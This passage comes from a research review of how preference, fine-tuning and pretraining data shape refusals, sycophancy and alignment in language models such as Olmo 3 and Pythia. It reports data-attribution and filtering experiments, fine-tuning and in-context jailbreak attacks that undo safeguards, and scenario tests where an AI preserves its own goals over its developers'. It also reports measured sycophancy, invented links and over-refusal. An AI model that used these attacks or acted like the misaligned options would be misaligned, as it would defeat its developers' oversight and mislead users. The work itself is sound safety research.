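A pair therefore ranks highly if its preferred response differs from its rejected one in the way that a harmful answer differs from a refusal. To check v, the researchers added it to the SFT model's activations. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on prompts without one.

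In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred response complied and the rejected response refused. The web version of *Probe-Based Data Attribution* summarises the top five, which include a poem mocking a public figure's looks and several sexually explicit comic stories. These are more tasteless than seriously dangerous, which may be why an automated grader preferred the responses that complied.

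To test whether the pairs caused the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri removed the highest-ranked ones or swapped their labels, then repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They did the same with pairs chosen in three other ways: at random, by a language-model judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses, and by LESS, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much training on each pair would promote the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on 120 prompts from real conversations, with 100 answers to each. A model retrained on the unmodified data gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time.

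| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activations | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations reduced harmful answers by about 63%, and swapping their labels reduced them by about 78%. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful answers, to 4.96%, perhaps because reversing so many labels weakens everything that DPO teaches. Compared with random changes of the same size, removing the chosen pairs lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points and swapping their labels lowered it by 3.3. Swapping's apparent advantage over removal may therefore not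 depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

Each figure comes from one training run, and the published error bars cover only the choice of prompts. The unmodified data and the three random removals gave rates between 6.67% and 8.18%. Their standard deviation, about 0.7 points, is a rough guide to how much retraining alone can change the result. The fall to 2.86% is much larger than that, but several of the differences between rankings are not, and no ranking is best at every size. The results are strong evidence that these pairs contributed to the behaviour, but weaker evidence that activations are the best way to find them.

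The activation ranking also looks cheap, at about 12 H100-hours or $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the cost of building the behaviour vector v. To build it, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without a formatting instruction, from both checkpoints. Grading those 3.2 million answers with a language model would cost around $2,000 at the toxicity ranking's price per response. Someone tracing a single behaviour might therefore spend less with the judge, which doesn't need v.

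Removing the 30,000 pairs did not hurt mathematics performance, with a GSM8K score of 72.9% compared with 72.5% for the original data, but swapping them lowered the score to 68.2%. Over-refusal, measured with XSTest, rose from 6.8% to 9.2% with removal and 11.2% with swapping. Swapping the same number of random pairs gave almost the same results, 68.5% on GSM8K and 10.8% on XSTest, so the side effects of swapping seem to come from the number of reversed labels rather than the choice of pairs.

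Removing whole sources reduced harmful answers the most. The researchers identified the four language models whose preferred responses were most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them. With the best ranking, this cut harmful answers to 1.17%. But those four models wrote the preferred response in about 92,600 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, and the published results include no random removal of that size for comparison.

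### Predicting the effects before training

This method needs a finished DPO model, because the behaviour vector comes from that model's harmful answers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. They did this work at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. They studied Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3. For the main test they used Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first trained on Olmo 3's SFT data.

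They passed the responses through the SFT model and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into many features. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as refusing a request or drawing a table. They then grouped related features and compared how often each group was active in preferred and rejected responses. A group that is active more often in preferred responses should become more common in the model's output after DPO.

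After DPO, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the different groups changed. Predictions about how the model's responses would change on particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. The researchers tested both on prompts from Dolci, so the figures don't show how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts. Rare behaviours are also harder to predict, since a typical group of related prompts makes up only about 0.1% of the data.

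One prediction was that DPO would make the model refuse less. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO, consistent with the rise in harmful answers at Olmo 3's DPO stage. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so some of the change was a general decline in refusing. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes many of the preference pairs behind the drop in refusals as jailbreaks presented as fiction, where the preferred response complies and the rejected response refuses.

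Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss of refusals while keeping DPO's other benefits. Besides removing pairs, they tested reward shaping, which changes the training objective. In DPO, the implicit reward for a response is r = β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), and the margin m is the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Reward shaping replaces r with

r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the response expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Reversing the sign promotes a wanted concept, such as refusing harmful requests.

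Across the four models, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Removing pairs can only keep the model from learning compliance from them, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can teach it to refuse more than the pairs alone would. A developer may therefore prefer reward shaping, but it is less useful for finding out what a model learned from particular examples, because it changes the training objective rather than the examples.

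Other problems were harder to fix. After DPO on Dolci, Llama 3.1 8B invented more web links in answers on sensitive topics and flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics. The best intervention reduced both behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The researchers also removed a set of questionable fan-fiction requests from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. They found a much larger set of similar examples in Olmo 3's SFT data, so the model had probably learned the behaviour before DPO.

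These experiments required the individual preferred and rejected responses, which Ai2 had released. As Ai2 (2026) explains, Goodfire could also change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with the official Olmo checkpoints. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, so replication by researchers without a stake in it would be valuable.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

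In both of Goodfire's studies, people could see what was wrong with the pairs by reading them. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Camila Blank and colleagues found a case where the data look harmless. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

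Olmo 3's preference data come from two main sources of 125,000 pairs each, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations. In one source, which Ai2 calls delta learning, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from a pool written by 23 open models. Blank and colleagues repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint on each source separately. The delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate of wrong switches to 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase.

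Swapping the labels on the delta-learning pairs lowered the rate to 0.6%, compared with 12% for the SFT model. The retrained model still answered all 1,000 questions correctly at first, so it had not lost the ability to answer them.

The explanation seems to be a difference between the two Qwen models. Under the same test, Qwen3-32B gave way 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO rewards whatever makes a response more typical of the model that wrote the preferred responses than of the model that wrote the rejected ones, and that can include a tendency to give way, even if no pair contains an example of it. The researchers therefore expected the trained model's sycophancy to rise with

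ln(s_C / s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates for the models that wrote the preferred (chosen) and rejected responses. They trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of language models, and this quantity accounted for 76% of the variation in the resulting rates. Imitating the preferred responses in SFT, with no rejected ones for contrast, produced less than half of DPO's increase.

Blank and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the responses from that of the prompts. Tülu 3 8B became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO. When they kept its DPO prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

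Individual pairs show little sign of sycophancy that a filter could detect. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant does not give in to a false correction in any of them. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Blank and colleagues used the activation ranking to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but this did not reduce sycophancy. They used a version of the behaviour vector that Xiao and Aranguri had found to be weaker, so a better ranking might do slightly more. But about 75,000 delta-learning pairs chosen at random were enough to produce the full effect, so a filter would have to remove a large part of the dataset to make much difference.

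Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, found that DPO on the same dataset barely changed sycophancy in general. They used three published sets of sycophancy tests, on which their SFT model already scored highly, whereas Blank and colleagues counted only how often the model abandoned correct answers. The difference in tests is a more likely explanation than the use of Llama instead of Olmo, because Blank and colleagues also saw the rate more than double when they trained Tülu 3 8B's Llama-based SFT model on Dolci. A laboratory auditing preference data for sycophancy could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on the test it chooses.

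### When removing SFT examples does no good

Removing examples can also fail in SFT. Rosser and Lee (Alignment Forum post, 2026) tried to remove seven behaviours that distinguish Olmo 3's Think SFT model from its base model. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal on political questions, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

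Full SFT runs were too expensive, so they trained on a sample of about 25,000 examples (1% of the data) and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They scored every example for each behaviour with four kinds of method: a language-model judge, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations), activation differences, and EK-FAC, which estimates an example's influence from gradients. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

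For most behaviours, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Stripping the bold markers from the training text did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

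The ranking methods worked in an easier test. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%, selecting them with the probe reduced it to 2.7%, and selecting them with the judge reduced it to zero. The judge correctly identified 97% of the bad examples. This test was much easier because the source to be found made up half the data rather than 0.2%.

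In the main experiment, targeted removal clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours but no increase in refusals. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples that the judge and probe had ranked highest for refusal.

### Why some behaviours resist filtering

The training method (SFT or DPO) doesn't reliably predict whether filtering works, since refusal responded to filtering in SFT and sycophancy did not respond in DPO. How narrow the behaviour sounds isn't a reliable guide either. Telling users that their feelings are valid is very specific, while refusing harmful requests covers a huge range of subjects. Three other differences explain the results better.

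The model may already have the behaviour before the stage that the researcher changes. Olmo 3's base model saw assistant-style text in mid-training, including examples from Tülu 3. In Rosser and Lee's tests, it gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for their SFT model. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the difference between the two models disappeared for some behaviours. SFT may only have made the model act as an assistant more often, and the model may have had most of its habits as an assistant before SFT. Almost any SFT data could do that, which would explain why coding problems were enough.

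To test this, they repeated two of the removals starting from a version of Olmo 3 without mid-training. Targeted filtering then worked somewhat better, especially at reducing how often the model told users that their feelings are valid. This supports the explanation only weakly, because much of both behaviours remained.

The cause may also be spread over so many examples that no small group matters. In the delta-learning data, every preferred response comes from the more sycophantic model, so training on almost any large sample produces the same tendency. By contrast, when a preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, the problem is visible in a single pair. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they put unwanted traits into 5% of the training data. Deleting the offending words worked well against a habit of mentioning goblins, but less reliably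 against diffuse traits such as cheerfulness or overconfidence.

The last difference is how well the scoring method recognises the relevant examples. A judge can read a refusal and infer how training on it is likely to affect a model, but it has much less evidence if a political lean comes from thousands of answers about other subjects.

Rosser and Lee's result is also weaker evidence about full-scale training than about their smaller version of it. Half of their SFT model's answers were unusable as assistant responses, compared with 2% for Ai2's released model. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions, too few to detect small benefits from filtering. A model might also learn some of these behaviours more firmly, and from more specific examples, in a full SFT run than in a short LoRA run.

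Researchers can run two quick checks before building elaborate rankings of the training examples. First, they can train on random subsets of the data, such as a half and a quarter. If a quarter produces the behaviour as strongly as the whole, removing 10% of the examples is unlikely to weaken it. Second, they can train only on an unrelated part of the data, such as coding. If the behaviour still appears, the model probably had it already or could learn it from almost any assistant data.

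### Removing, relabelling or replacing

Under the DPO formula, relabelling a bad pair shifts the balance of the data about twice as far as removing it. Suppose that, for one type of request, the preferred response complies in 60 of 100 pairs and refuses in the other 40. Removing 20 of the 60 leaves 40 of each, so the data favour neither response. Swapping the labels on those 20 instead leaves 40 pairs that favour compliance and 60 that favour refusal, so training now pushes the model towards refusal.

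Removing examples is a better test of whether they caused a behaviour than relabelling them, because removal adds no new training signal. It needs a control arm that loses the same number of randomly chosen examples. Relabelling removes the original signal and also adds the opposite one. If harmful answers fall after relabelling, that doesn't prove the original pairs caused them, since extra training on refusals could reduce harmful answers whatever their cause.

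Relabelling is a riskier repair because it relies on the ranking being right. Chang and colleagues found only about 16,500 pairs with safety prompts in the data for OLMo 2 1B. If the 7B data are similar, many of the 30,000 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri swapped may have had nothing to do with safety, and swapping those teaches the model to prefer worse answers. Swapping pairs that do concern safety can also teach the model to over-refuse. Even before any swapping, one pair favoured refusing a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. A researcher who wants to relabel should first read a sample of the pairs near the cut-off, not just those at the top of the ranking.

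Replacing examples keeps their number fixed and can keep the prompts fixed too, so it suits questions about which features of the responses matter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave OLMo 2 1B unusual habits and beliefs by changing small parts of its preference data and training from the SFT checkpoint. It changed about 1.2% of the pairs to make the model mention Italian food. To teach false facts about baking, it added synthetic pairs, about 2.4% of the data, in which the two responses differed only in the fact concerned. A safety experiment can use the same design, with two responses of similar length and style that differ only in whether they comply.

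When a behaviour is spread across the whole dataset, replacement is usually the only practical choice of the three. Removing enough delta-learning pairs to prevent sycophancy would also remove much of what makes the data useful, and reversing them would teach the model to prefer a weaker model's answers. Blank and colleagues suggest taking preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose from a large pool of models. SFT examples have no rejected response to swap in, so changing what they teach always means writing or finding a new response.

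## Changing pretraining data: full reruns and forks from a checkpoint

Post-training experiments start from a fixed base model, but some safety measures change the pretraining data. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit content and personal data from the pretraining corpus. To test such a measure, researchers can train a new model from random weights on the changed data (a full rerun) or continue training from a saved checkpoint (a fork), which changes only the tokens after that checkpoint.

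Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a fork that repeats the last tenth of pretraining takes about a tenth as much compute as a full rerun. Comparing two forks from one checkpoint is also less noisy than comparing two full reruns, because the forks share the random variation from before the checkpoint.

The result of a fork may hold only for the checkpoint it started from, and a fork cannot remove what that checkpoint has already learned. A researcher who wants to know what a model would be like if it had never been trained on certain text needs a full rerun. Forks are better suited to adding text, or to replacing text late in training.

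### Pythia's pronoun experiment

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues used forks to test whether the pronouns in a model's training text affect its gender bias. They took four of the deduplicated Pythia models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters) and went back to the checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training (the last 7%). They loaded the weights and optimizer state, then repeated the rest of training on the same text in the same order, except that feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. For the 1.4B model, they also made a longer fork covering the last 63 billion tokens (21% of training).

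Biderman and colleagues tested the models on WinoBias, which measures how often a model prefers the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation. Every fork preferred it less often than the original model did, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. However, the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and they could not tell whether the model or the test was responsible. The forks became only marginally worse at LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

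The researchers could replay Pythia's training batches exactly, so the pronouns were the only difference in the text. By the usual approximation for training compute, the fork of the 6.9B model would take about 600 hours on one H100, compared with about 8,600 hours for a full rerun.

Each condition had only one run, and the control was the original Pythia model. Since even an identical rerun can give a noticeably different model, a second fork trained on unmodified text would have been a better control. The agreement between four model sizes partly makes up for not having one. The forks also don't show how biased a model would be if the pronouns were swapped throughout its corpus, since text near the end of training may affect the model more than the same text near the beginning.

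### Removing hazardous knowledge with a full rerun

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text requires a rerun, because a late checkpoint has already been trained on it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models from random weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The models differ in how strictly the researchers removed text about dual-use biology, which is useful in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon.

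The filter has two stages. First, a program flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. A small classifier then predicts which of the flagged documents are about the hazardous topics. The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. The weak version removes only the flagged documents that the classifier also identifies as hazardous, which was 4.96% of documents in mid-training. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

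O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with biology questions from WMDP. Three other language models could answer 405 of the questions correctly from the answer options alone, so the researchers removed those from the multiple-choice test. They also ran a cloze version, in which the model is not shown the options together and the researchers check which answer it gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

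| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models score lower than the unfiltered one on questions about the hazardous topics, and on the cloze test they do about as well as guessing. The table cannot show which filter is best, because each filter has only one training run and the choice of the 868 multiple-choice questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.6 points.

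The apparent gains in general ability are equally uncertain. They come mostly from LAMBADA, where the models scored between 47% and 54%. Without LAMBADA, the five averages are within a point of each other. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably conclude that filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities, but one run per filter is too few to detect a loss of about a point.

A filtered model might also score badly because filtering removed examples of multiple-choice questions along with the biology, leaving it with less training on the format. To rule this out, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on about 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, from which they had removed biology with the same list of terms. Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten, so the filtered model's lower score did reflect less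 knowledge of biology.

The experiment isolates the effect of removing everything the filter flagged, which included more than hazardous knowledge. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter therefore also removed a lot of ordinary biology. The researchers also trained a model with a much more lenient classifier, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

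It is also unclear how much each phase matters, because no model in the release has filtering in only one phase. Mid-training alone could be enough to teach the hazardous material, since 30% of its tokens were academic or encyclopedic text. Researchers could test this by running filtered mid-training from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues released from the end of pretraining. This fork would take about 1,400 H100-hours, a tenth of the compute for a full rerun.

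### Resistance to later fine-tuning

The main reason to filter pretraining data, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse, is that anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the refusals away. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on 305 million tokens of papers about the hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps. They ran each attack four times, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA.

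O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. Circuit breaking only hides knowledge, so almost any further training can recover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

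Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker. They expect an attacker to have more trouble obtaining good training data, and note that the WMDP questions and papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to assemble.

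The repeated attacks measure how much results vary between attacks on the same model, but not between pretraining runs. Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining cost $476,000. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation for a run.

### Filtering harmful behaviour

Filtering less clearly helps when the target is a tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, rather than a body of facts. The variants in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) add four changes step by step: filtering harmful text, rewriting it, tagging it, and including refusals in the pretraining data.

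Testing every combination of four measures would take 16 models, whereas a step-by-step design, which adds them in sequence, takes five, including the control. But the difference between one variant and the next shows only what a measure contributes on top of those already in place. If rewriting seems to add little after filtering, that may be because filtering had already removed most of the text that needed rewriting. Adding the measures in another order could change the estimated effect of each.

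The tags also complicate comparisons between models, because they change how a model generates text as well as what it learns. After training with tags, *Safety Pretraining* uses SafeBeam, a procedure that picks each next token to make the harmfulness tag unlikely to follow. To learn how the tagged data changed the model's weights, a researcher has to compare the models with SafeBeam switched off. A separate comparison can show what SafeBeam adds.

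O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants from the project, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Filtering made the assistant only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and substantially easier to jailbreak with a prompt full of examples of compliance. They suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not against general tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text. Maini and colleagues had already speculated that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

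The explanation fits both sets of results, but the two comparisons differ in more than the kind of text removed. The biology models have four times as many parameters as the others and no assistant training, and the researchers tested what the models knew rather than whether they would help. A fairer test would apply each filter to the same corpus and give the resulting models the same post-training.

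### Adding text about how AI systems behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models learn how to behave partly from what they read about AI. They trained 6.9B models on the same scale as *Deep Ignorance*, with 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training, in four variants:

- Unfiltered: the ordinary text, with whatever it happens to contain about AI.
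- Filtered: the same text without most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other documents from the corpus took its place.
- Misalignment upsampled: the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems do the wrong thing.
- Alignment upsampled: the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems do the right thing.

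The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will follow the developers' goals or preserve the system's own. The misalignment score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

For 2,671 of the scenarios, drawn from articles about AI safety, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The textbook scenarios therefore show whether the effect extends beyond situations that the synthetic documents describe. These are the scores of the base models, before any post-training:

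| Variant | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | 9% | 6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two upsampled models. The alignment-upsampled model was trained on more synthetic text than the unfiltered one, and on more text about AI and about high-stakes decisions. The misalignment-upsampled model was trained on similar amounts of all three, and its documents differed from the alignment-upsampled model's mainly in what the AI system decides to do. It scored 42 points higher than the alignment-upsampled model on the article scenarios and 34 points higher on the textbook ones.

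Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data lowered the score by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other, which is some evidence that filtering can change a model's tendencies. But adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and choosing between two options is a much easier test than withstanding a jailbreak.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, based closely on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the alignment-upsampled model 9%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25. The safety examples in this post-training mostly concern toxic content and dangerous requests, whereas the scenarios concern deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have closed more of the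 gap.

Contrary to the paper's theory, the misalignment-upsampled model scored better than the unfiltered model after post-training. The researchers suggest that extra exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. The difference could also be due to chance, because they pretrained each variant only once. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, which was too much compute for them to repeat, and their error bars cover only variation across the eight versions of the prompt.

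In Chang and colleagues' study, over-refusal varied between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If misalignment scores vary about as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be chance variation of that size, but the rise from 45% to 51% could easily be. After post-training, the alignment-upsampled model averaged 45% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues say they cannot distinguish a loss of this size from ordinary variation between runs.

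For the unfiltered control, Tice and colleagues reused a pretraining checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance*, which saved most of the cost of a run. They trained the upsampled models themselves, with the data in a different order, so these models differ from the control in more than the added documents.

### Adding the same text later

Tice and colleagues also used forks to find out when in training the synthetic documents matter. One set of models starts from the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint and gets the documents only in mid-training. Another set starts from the end of mid-training and trains on another billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training.

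Adding the documents later had a larger effect on base models, in both directions. After post-training, the model that had read aligned examples throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had read them only in the last billion tokens. The second model needed about a tenth as many synthetic tokens and, by the usual approximation, only about 30 H100-hours of extra training, so a laboratory can try many versions of the documents to improve them.

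The unfiltered model did not train for the extra billion tokens, so it is not an exact control for the late forks. Continued training can change a model's behaviour whatever the text contains, so a fork that repeated a billion tokens of ordinary mid-training text would be a better control.

### Six forks from one checkpoint

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026) includes this kind of control. Cen Lu and two colleagues took OLMo 2 1B at an early checkpoint, after about 49 billion tokens, and trained six branches from it for another 500 million tokens each. Each branch had a different source of text for this final window:

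- ordinary educational web pages, which serve as the control
- web pages chosen by another quality filter
- discussion of how AI systems and people ought to behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of them
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

Every branch then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs chosen for general helpfulness. This DPO makes the models refuse much less, and the experiment tests whether the final window changes how much refusals drop.

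If R is the percentage of harmful requests that branch c refuses after a given stage, its erosion is

E(c) = R(c, SFT) − R(c, DPO)

Protection is how much less a branch loses than the web-text branch:

P(c) = E(web) − E(c)

A positive value means that the branch held on to more of its refusals. The researchers calculate both quantities separately for three sets of harmful requests and then average them. The results for the web-text and safety-text branches, in percentage points, were:

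| Requests from | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%, so a developer who tested them then would have seen little difference. After DPO, they refused 57.3% and 64.2%. The safety-text branch's refusal rate fell by 8.2 points less, but 1.3 of those points come from its lower starting rate, and it finished 6.9 points ahead. A report should therefore give the refusal rates as well as the erosion.

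The researchers also ran the same SFT and DPO on the original checkpoint, without a final window, and it lost 37.8 points. Training on more web text alone had therefore reduced erosion by 5.6 points. If they had used the original checkpoint as their control, they would have credited the safety text with 13.8 points of protection instead of 8.2.

They checked the measurements in several other ways. They removed the BeaverTails prompts that also appeared in the safety text's sources, almost a fifth of the total. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", then confirmed the result with a trained classifier. The original safety-text branch had gone through its 219 million tokens 2.3 times, so they repeated it with a single pass, and most of the protection remained.

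### Content and order

Filtered web pages and mathematics gave no protection, and discussion of how AI should behave gave almost none overall, even though it contained more refusal phrases than the safety text. But synthetic educational text also helped, mostly on XSTest. After DPO, that branch's overall refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the safety-text branch (p = 0.59). Some of the protection may therefore come from a property that the two corpora share, rather than from the safety content itself.

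To separate the effect of order from that of content, the researchers trained two more branches on the same two corpora, 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million of safety text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest in the branch trained on the safety text last, compared with 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 in the branch trained on it first. The average loss was 15 points smaller with the safety text last. Since both branches were trained on the same text, any systematic difference between them must come from the order.

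The result also matters when choosing between a fork and a rerun, because a fork always puts the changed data last and so may overstate the effect the same data would have if it were spread through pretraining. Tice and colleagues found something similar in their base models, but not after post-training.

### How far the effect extends

A replication on Pythia 1B, forked at about 50 billion tokens, gave a result in the same direction. The refusal rate fell by 25.3 points in the web-text branch and by 10.5 points in the safety-text branch. The branches were less well matched after SFT here, with refusal rates of 84.3% and 79.6%. The safety-text branch's lower starting point accounts for nearly 5 points of the 14.8-point difference between the drops, but that branch still finished about 10 points ahead.

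The effect also appeared with other kinds of post-training. The researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 points in the safety-text branch. When the researchers kept DPO but used votes from human users as the preference data, protection was only 2.3 points, partly because this smaller dataset eroded refusals much less.

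Protection almost disappeared when the window was tiny compared with the training before it. The researchers added the same 500 million tokens at later checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B:

| Tokens before the fork | Window as a share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

These figures include the overlapping BeaverTails prompts, which is why one is 9.1 instead of 8.2. The middle value had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds, so it is compatible with no protection.

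A later checkpoint differs from an early one in more than the relative size of the window. The branches from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint still refused over 99% of AdvBench requests after DPO, so the safety text had almost no erosion to prevent on that benchmark. The researchers therefore also shortened the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but one of 5 million gave almost none. This second comparison uses the same checkpoint but changes the amount of safety text, so neither comparison on its own proves that the window's relative size is what matters.

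The ratio is not a general rule for late data. Tice and colleagues' late forks added 500 million synthetic tokens after 550 billion others, or about 0.09%, and still had a large effect after post-training. Their documents described the same kinds of decision that the test covers, whereas the safety text had to influence how a later stage of training changed the model. A researcher planning a fork should try at least two window sizes on the behaviour of interest rather than borrow a threshold from another experiment.

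But the safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, and scored 0.9 points lower on four capability tests. Measured by a classifier, the harmfulness of the two branches' answers differed weakly at most. The safety text thus seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than it preserved an ability to recognise harm. In the Pythia replication, however, the branches refused harmless requests equally often.

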